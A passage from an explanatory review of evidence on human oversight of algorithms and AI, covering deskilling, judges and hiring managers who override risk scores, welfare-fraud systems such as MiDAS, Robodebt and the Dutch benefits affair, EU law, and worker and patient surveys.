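Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a decline in skill is not always harmful. They use the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, so that people practise that part less and can turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who no longer scans every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the folds of the bowel that can hide them, or to decide which growths need removal. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the software is missing, degraded or misleading.

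This standard is sensible, but it is easy to claim that reallocation has happened. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the Polish endoscopists had improved at anything else. A hospital that defends a falling detection rate as reallocation should be able to name the skill that has improved and show that patients benefit from it.

People also need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, a programmer who forgets how to trace a fault through a program can no longer judge the code that the AI writes, whereas forgetting the exact syntax of a command does little harm because an error message or a quick search will supply it. Giving up a skill is therefore reasonable when the tool does the job at least as well, people don't need the skill to check the tool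 or to learn something more advanced, and the work can wait or go to someone else if the tool fails. Searching for polyps doesn't yet meet those conditions, because software raises detection in many trials but not in every clinic, and a patient who is already sedated can't wait for a repair.

### Practice without AI

The usual remedy is to work regularly with the AI turned off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for endoscopists, in routine work or simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees. Levartovsky and Kopylov acknowledge that professional societies have little evidence for the training guidelines they are writing. None of the studies described here randomly assigned professionals to keep practising without AI and then compared them with colleagues who did not.

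The Polish endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies were already alternating between assisted and unassisted work, the proposed remedy for skill loss. They performed 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, about 34 each, and detection still fell. If the fall was real, alternating did not prevent it. The Norwegian endoscopists, who stopped using the software completely, showed no clear loss, which would fit a skill that returns after a longer break from the software. Practice may also work only with feedback. An endoscopist who misses a polyp in an unassisted examination usually never finds out, so she may repeat the same careless search for months. Recorded examinations with known findings would show her what she missed.

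Recordings would also avoid putting patients at risk. If the software helps, a doctor who examines a patient without it for practice may miss an adenoma whose detection could have prevented cancer. Unassisted examinations of real patients are easier to justify where the software has shown no benefit, as at Zhou's hospital, or where patients know about the arrangement and agree to it.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. This could reveal a decline across a department, but it will not work for individual doctors unless they do a great many examinations. If a doctor finds adenomas in 30 per cent of patients, her rate could differ by 13 points between one set of 100 examinations and the next by chance, so a real fall of six points could not be distinguished from random variation. A standard set of recorded cases would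 measure skill more precisely, because every doctor would face the same polyps.

For people who are still learning, the evidence for changing the tool is better than the evidence for taking it away. The Turkish tutor and most of the steering experiments suggest that AI does less harm, and sometimes helps, when it makes people do part of the work. Employers could ask for similar settings in the assistants they give to junior staff, but they may have to press for them because a tool that withholds answers is slower and more irritating to use. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. They attribute this neglect partly to AI companies having little to gain from encouraging people to use their products less, and argue that regulation will be necessary.

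## Records and inquiries from courts, employers and public agencies

Courts, employers and public agencies record far more decisions than any experiment can include, and those decisions affect real people. But the records seldom show what would have happened if someone had decided differently. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court if released. In a screening trial, by contrast, researchers can follow patients until a missed cancer appears.

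### Mistakes that leave no trace

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If the judge had released him and he had disappeared, everyone would have seen her mistake. If he would have turned up for trial, jailing him was also a mistake, but no record can show it. Nor can records show whether a loan applicant whom a bank turned down would have repaid the loan, or whether a job applicant whom a manager rejected would have done the job well.

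McKay points out that this may make decision-makers harsher, because only their lenient mistakes can embarrass them. It also makes overrides hard to evaluate, because researchers can count how many defendants committed an offence after a judge released them against an algorithm's advice, but not how many of those detained against its advice would have committed no offence if released.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

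Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. For each defendant, the judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They also saw details that the algorithm ignored, such as the full charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from court staff. They usually decided from this information before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

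The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended for release, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended for detention.

A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how the 80 per cent with the lowest scores would have behaved. The effect of her discretion is

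Δ = M − M*,

where M is the misconduct rate among the people she released and M* is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released in the same number. A positive Δ means that her choices led to more misconduct without freeing anyone extra.

Nobody can observe M* directly because it includes people whom the judge detained. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below that score.

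On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Sixty-nine per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The study doesn't show what proportion of individual overrides improved the outcome, and a judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have made many good overrides.

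Angelova and colleagues also report that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate among released defendants (14.7 per cent) than the judges achieved (15.9 per cent). Total misconduct would still have been higher. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so about 13.2 in every 100 defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14.7 if everyone had been released. The stronger argument for the algorithm is that it could have prevented about 300 incidents a year while releasing as many people as the judges did.

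The better judges used the tool's information in much the same way as the others and overrode it about as often. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After one of them heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, her release rate for other defendants fell (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024).

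These differences between judges persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases, after allowing for chance. A court could in principle let its best judges override the algorithm freely and limit the rest, but Angelova and colleagues warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones. Experience, party and legal training did not help to predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but using that background to decide who may exercise discretion would be crude and unfair.

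About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so this court did not generally have to choose between accuracy and fairness. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, both the algorithm and the test used to assess the judges will overstate the risk posed by people from those neighbourhoods.

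### Who benefits from a lenient recommendation

In Kentucky, judges' overrides widened a racial gap. Court staff scored defendants on 12 questions, such as whether they had another case pending (7 points) or a previous misdemeanour conviction (2 points). Judges were told only whether the total made the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, though a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words.

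*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines the effect of the recommendation itself, which was possible because the calculation of risk did not change. It compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about half. Some judges may not have looked at the risk levels until the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright (2025) estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

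Recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the judges already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime. The results are consistent with this, though the study did not observe the judges' motives. If so, a recommendation can affect accountability even when the human keeps full power to reject it.

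The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who got lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. If every judge had followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the difference in response came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants changed their behaviour less, whatever the defendant's race. This mechanism differs from selective adherence, and asking each judge to treat people consistently would not remove it. The racial analysis deserves some caution because it comes from the 2024 version of the paper and does not appear in the outline of the 2025 version.

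The law had much less effect than it could have had. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas full compliance would have raised it to 100 per cent. This can be consistent with Albright's larger figures, because some defendants who now paid nothing would previously have paid bail and been released anyway.

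Public pressure does not clearly make judges use algorithmic recommendations better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the vote.

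### Hiring against the test

Managers who hire against a test's recommendations also tend to get worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that used an online questionnaire to help fill low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

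Firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and it increased how long new workers stayed by about 25 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, even compared with managers at the same site who had similar applicants.

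This does not prove that the exceptions caused the difference. The firms' records did not include job offers, so some yellow applicants may have got the job only because the green ones had turned it down. Hoffman and colleagues also could not see how rejected applicants would have performed. As a partial substitute, they looked at people whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had to wait stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow ones about 12 per cent longer. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they picked first should have stayed longer. Green applicants who had to wait also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

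Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which the firms recorded for about a quarter of workers, so the data don't support the idea that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work harder. They did not test whether exceptions helped or hurt particular racial groups, so the study cannot show whether limiting managers' discretion would make hiring fairer. It also provides little evidence about skilled jobs, where an interviewer may notice more that a questionnaire misses.

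None of these tools resembles a current AI system. Albright describes Kentucky's as a checklist, and the city in the other bail study also added up points, though Angelova and colleagues found that its tool predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. People may respond differently to a system that gives fluent explanations or uses the whole file. If the system used the whole file, people would have less information that it lacked, and so fewer good reasons to override it. A persuasive explanation might also stop them from acting on the good reasons they still had.

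### Michigan with and without staff

Judges and hiring managers could intervene but often did so badly, whereas Michigan removed people from many decisions altogether. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system for detecting fraudulent benefit claims. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), claimants were found to have committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. They had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

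The system could also start collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking money directly from people's wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. People who had moved house or misunderstood the form could therefore lose money without any official considering whether they had lied.

MiDAS decided some cases alone and others with some staff involvement, which allows a rare comparison:

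| | Cases reviewed | Share reversed or found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The second row comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which lists 6,872 reversals, although the Associated Press (2017) reported 44 per cent at the time. The 93 per cent figure comes from an earlier state review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). According to testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly, however, 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong. On either figure, the automated findings were much worse.

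The comparison suggests that staff prevented some errors, but it cannot show how many. The agency did not assign cases at random, and those that reached staff may have had stronger evidence. The 47.5 per cent is also an interim figure, based on about half of the 28,000 cases that reached staff. After the full review, the Associated Press reported that the state had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases. If that total included the fully automated cases, and 93 per cent of them were wrong, the reversal rate for the rest must have been well above half.

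Staff could not fix the cause of most of the reversals. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An employee who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. Excluding those cases, the agency reversed only about 13 per cent of the determinations it had reviewed.

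Human review therefore failed largely because the people and the computer applied the same bad rule. More time per case would not have helped unless someone had the authority to reject the rule or the duty to ask for weekly pay records. Some of these reversals may have cleared people who did commit fraud, since the agency reversed a case whenever the employer did not supply a weekly breakdown. But a state should have evidence of fraud before it takes money from the person it accuses.

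Few individuals were held responsible. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reassigned its director, and the state agreed to settle with the people affected for $20 million, by which time they had waited nearly nine years. In 2023 the appeals court granted two supervisors immunity from a claim by four claimants because earlier cases had not clearly established that notices and appeals of this kind were inadequate. The court did not find that the system had treated the claimants fairly.

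### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Between 2016 and 2019 a programme called Robodebt compared what welfare recipients had told the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records. Where it lacked dates for the earnings, it spread recipients' annual income evenly over the year, so that people with irregular work seemed to owe money. Centrelink's staff had previously asked employers for pay records, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes by finding payslips that were several years old.

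Staff were formally responsible for validating the debts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), says that many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since in theory the staff had the power and understanding to stop a notice. That seems too hard on the staff. If the targets punish anyone who stops to check, managers have taken away much of the power that the procedure gives staff.

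The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The royal commission that investigated it reported in July 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal, and that in 2014, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice against averaging. The commission criticised ministers and senior public servants and, in a sealed chapter, referred individuals to other bodies for possible civil or criminal action. By its account, the main failure occurred well above the staff who handled the notices, because careful checking could not have made an unlawful calculation lawful.

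In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for manual checks. Human involvement was greatest for applicants to whom the model gave high risk scores, and this scrutiny became part of the harm. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the selected files were not told why those files had high scores. They could examine a family's paperwork, but they could not see that nationality had contributed to the file's selection, or explain this to the parents.

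The tax authority made the damage worse by interpreting the law to mean that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

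The two affairs are poor evidence either that adding a person makes a system just or that people add nothing. An official who knew why a file had been selected, and who could reduce a demand out of proportion to the mistake, might have spared many families. The Dutch officials did not know why files had been selected, and the authority's reading of the law did not allow them to reduce such demands.

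### The Minab school strike

The role AI played in the deadliest recent case is not yet known. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI.

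Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

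These explanations have different implications for human involvement. If the intelligence was years out of date, a careful officer might have approved the same target without AI. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the failure was one of authority. If officers accepted targets because the system had listed them, the failure was automation bias. The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show which explanation is right, because many people may have been reviewing targets at once and planners may have examined some long before. Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with all three explanations, since it doesn't reveal what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

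### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

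Rules that cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing give organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the scope for this in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. As a matter of good practice, the European Data Protection Supervisor similarly wants organisations to presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to build their oversight accordingly.

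The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what the reviewer needs. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include many in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

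These duties cover much of what went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands, but they would be easy to meet formally without making oversight effective. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help each should get. Advisers could override its classification, and an inspector who looked only at the software would have found that the override worked. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from their superiors.

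The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and protection from reprisals when they overrule a system. It also rejects using people to make up for a system that doesn't work, because an organisation that expects people to catch the errors may be less inclined to test the system properly. The paper is guidance on technology and does not interpret the law, so a reviewer given ten seconds per case cannot rely on it against her employer.

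### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green (not the Green who wrote on moral deskilling) raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Such policies can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, because a person will supposedly correct it. They can also create a moral crumple zone by shifting responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the employee who operates it.

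The bail study gives this objection considerable support, since most judges made worse decisions when they used their discretion. The hiring study also supports it. The evidence from Michigan is less clear, because determinations with some staff involvement held up better than those without. A legislature that responded to Green by abolishing human review without changing anything else might recreate the worst part of MiDAS, the determinations made without staff.

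Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all, and then show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. Without such evidence, it would not be enough for the agency to say that a human makes the final decision. The public and its representatives could review the agency's case and reject it.

Such a test could use planted errors, as experiments on automation bias do, with the agency's own staff and its real time limits and targets. It would probably have exposed the weak oversight in Poland, but it might have missed the problem with Michigan's averaging rule. If the testers had accepted quarterly averages as proof of fraud, employees who applied the rule faithfully would have scored well. The people who decide which answers are correct therefore need to be independent of the agency, and should include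 lawyers and people who have claimed the benefit.

Some effects of oversight also appear only after a system is deployed. The court in Angelova and colleagues' study could not have learned from any earlier test which judges would react to an unrelated violent case, and judges or managers may behave better when they know they are being tested. An agency could keep learning after deployment by assigning cases to reviewers at random, recording the reason for every override and tracking the results. It could also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions, because most people who are wrongly accused or refused never appeal.

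This would be expensive, and agencies often buy automated systems to save money. Michigan has returned to automation in a different programme. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state is using AI to help decide applications for food aid. The agency says it wants to reduce errors. Under Green's proposal, it would first have to show that its caseworkers can recognise the new system's errors.

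## What workers and the people affected report

Records of decisions seldom show how the work felt to workers or what the people affected would have wanted. Interviews and surveys can show how people understand autonomy, fairness and responsibility, and what they fear losing. But they are poor evidence of skill or accuracy, because people often misjudge both. Some students, for example, greatly overestimated how much AI would teach them.

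People may also say they want one thing and choose another. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites research suggesting that physicians may not prescribe the treatments they say they prefer, and that house buyers who want large plots may buy smaller ones.

### Nurses and residents in German care homes

For *A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making*, Schlicht and Räker (2023) interviewed 15 nurses and 13 care-home residents about everyday nursing decisions. In two scenarios, one about bodily care and one about social contact, a nurse had to choose between respecting a resident's wishes and providing care against them. In a third, a short-staffed nurse had to choose between comforting one person and doing routine work for many. Participants considered each scenario with and without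 AI support. The researchers did not define the ethical principles, and they left out non-maleficence, partly to avoid distressing the residents.

For the participants, beneficence meant looking after people's emotional well-being as well as meeting basic needs and preventing physical harm. They described nurses noticing what someone needs, taking responsibility for it and adapting the care to the situation.

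They understood autonomy in two ways. Some thought residents should make their own decisions without interference, with nurses supplying information. Others had a more relational view, in which nurses protect a resident's sense of identity and make decisions with her, especially if she has a cognitive impairment. Software that informs residents better would support autonomy in the first sense, but the second depends on the nurse knowing the resident well.

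Participants agreed that justice rules out discrimination and requires nurses to share their time fairly, but disagreed about what is fair. Some wanted equal attention for everyone, while others wanted more for residents with greater needs. They also pointed out that some residents are more "visible" than others, and that some cannot say what they need.

Schlicht and Räker do not report the two groups' definitions separately, and all the quotations illustrating them in the main text come from nurses. This matters because nurses have power over residents. One nurse acknowledged this and feared that AI would increase the imbalance.

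The residents' published remarks about AI are few. One preferred talking to a nurse who was not also operating a device, and wondered whether an inexperienced nurse who relied on software would ever learn to make such decisions without it. Another thought that some nurses make little effort to understand what is wrong, and that software might do better.

Nurses had similar hopes and fears. They worried that they would miss non-verbal signs and think less about why a resident had refused care. One nurse expected software to favour whichever choice helped the most people, regardless of how anyone felt. But nurses also thought it could guide new colleagues in an emergency, give residents something like a second opinion, and draw attention to people in need who are easily overlooked.

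These predictions were about hypothetical systems, and the interviews ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The predictions are more useful for deciding what to monitor in a care home than for forecasting what AI will do there. The study also excluded residents with cognitive impairments, whose autonomy is hardest to protect, so it lacks their views on what autonomy should mean.

### When patients want a human to decide

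Patients generally want doctors to use AI but to keep control of decisions. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, found this among 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. These patients also preferred AI whose outputs could be explained. The sample was not random, so it cannot give reliable percentages for any country.

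*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* gives some clues about the reasons. In that survey, 64 per cent of respondents thought that healthcare should use AI, but 50 per cent said they could not trust a computer to make medical decisions, against 23 per cent who could. Respondents were divided on whether AI would make fewer errors than doctors, but 93 per cent agreed that it is important to be treated as a person. A radiologist who approves the software's result without meeting the patient does little to satisfy that wish, while a doctor who explains the result to her in person may do more, even if the doctor had less influence on the diagnosis.

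Some patients would give up human judgement for better accuracy. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found that most patients preferred doctors who use AI to doctors or AI alone, but that a minority would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. Others want a say regardless of accuracy. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of participants thought it important to be involved in deciding whether AI is used in their care. One participant insisted on making that decision "even if it's 100% accurate".

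Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, asked 1,099 people in Germany to rate designs for a system that detects tax fraud. The designs differed on seven principles, including fairness, accuracy and how independently the machine acted. On average, respondents valued the principles about equally, but groups of respondents had very different priorities. The researchers note that people may not want human control where they suspect officials of bias or corruption.

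### What people choose

In at least one experiment, people acted on their preference for human doctors. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes a test in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. Forty per cent signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and 26 per cent when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate.

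The same article describes an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults. Participants trusted a physician less, and were less willing to seek care, when the physician was described as using AI. This gives clinics a motive to keep quiet about their use of AI. But patients who don't know about it cannot decide whether to accept it, so a clinic that respects autonomy has to disclose this use and either accept some loss of trust or regain that trust with evidence.

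In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants given the choice took the AI, possibly because it was more convenient.

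Their choice does not contradict the patient surveys, because applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. Asking people only whether they want "a human involved" would not distinguish between these roles. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, so a rule requiring human interviewers on the applicants' behalf could have denied many of them both the option they preferred and a better chance of a job.

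### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition rusting

Workers' accounts can reveal changes in how they work before anyone measures a loss of skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiotherapy. The staff were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who plan how radiation is delivered to a tumour). The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud while using the software.

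The software made planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. Another participant accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them, which is a problem for explicability as well as for skill.

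By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. Staff first called the software a "teammate" or "assistant", but some later feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". These fears concern autonomy in Bankins and Formosa's sense, because staff still approved the plans but felt less able to form their own view.

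Some workers stayed careful. Experienced doctors said they distrusted the AI in unusual cases, and one ignored it for a difficult palliative patient. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI, and a physicist ran a weekly contest to predict the software's output, with a free coffee for the winner. The contest made people think before they saw the answer, much like the cognitive forcing that researchers have tested.

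How much skill the staff lost is uncertain. The researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI and report that it took longer than it used to, but they give no earlier timings and had no comparison group. Repeated workshops about the effects of AI may also have encouraged participants to notice problems or to blame the software for them. The hospital also changed the software during the study. Staff wanted help judging when to rely on it, so the hospital added a display of which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why. The observed drop in the number of plans is stronger evidence than the remarks about intuition, though one good plan may be enough for a routine case.

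### Confidence and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people from many occupations who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of them, for example by checking a fact against another source.

Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds that someone reported thinking critically about the task, while each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds. These are correlations, and people may reasonably check less when the AI is good at the task. But if using AI makes workers less confident in themselves, as some of the radiotherapy staff described, they may also become less likely to question the AI.

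Participants said AI reduced the effort of recalling information in 72 per cent of the relevant tasks, but the effort of evaluating it in only 55 per cent. In 16 per cent of tasks, evaluation took more effort. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from doing the work to overseeing it. The survey cannot show whether people's thinking got worse, because participants may have confused thinking less with finding the work easier.

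People's reasons for not thinking critically help determine who is at fault. Forty-four mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the AI's output, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough. Telling them to be more careful would achieve little unless their employers also gave them time or assigned the checking to someone who could do it.

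### How employers decide which skills to keep

Interviews with people who advise on introducing AI suggest that employers may not consider these effects. For *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, Huseynova interviewed eight people, including a university's chief AI officer, a bank's AI strategist, a workforce consultant and several researchers. Most welcomed the loss of manual and data-entry skills because it would free people for more interesting work.

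Interviewees gave two motives for introducing AI. One was saving time and effort, and the other, according to three of them, was increasing control over workers. The bank strategist proposed automating tasks that take a long time but little effort, and leaving people the tasks that demand a lot of both. That is sensible for productivity, but it leaves out whether a junior employee learns the business through the slow, easy tasks, and whether someone will need the skill to check the AI.

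One interviewee, a journalist, said AI could make creative work less satisfying. For example, a company might generate a design with AI and then hire a skilled graphic designer only to fix the details. The designer would still be involved in every design but would lose the part of the work she trained for. The example was hypothetical, and eight interviews, mostly with advisers and researchers, cannot show how common such decisions are. Huseynova recommends including employees in decisions about AI, which would give them some power to choose what to delegate.

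### The burden of checking

Human involvement can be excessive when checking AI output overloads people or takes them away from better work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before the company adopts them. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

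| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5-fold to developers' own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest was due to AI. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

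A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read good code carefully and had nothing to add. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, if the unreviewed share went from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which may mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary and the company was right to drop it. But developers reverse only the faults they notice, and the measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, so dropping it may reduce explicability even if the code works. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. This is better than letting overloaded reviewers decide by default, because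 the company can reserve their time for changes that could do serious damage.

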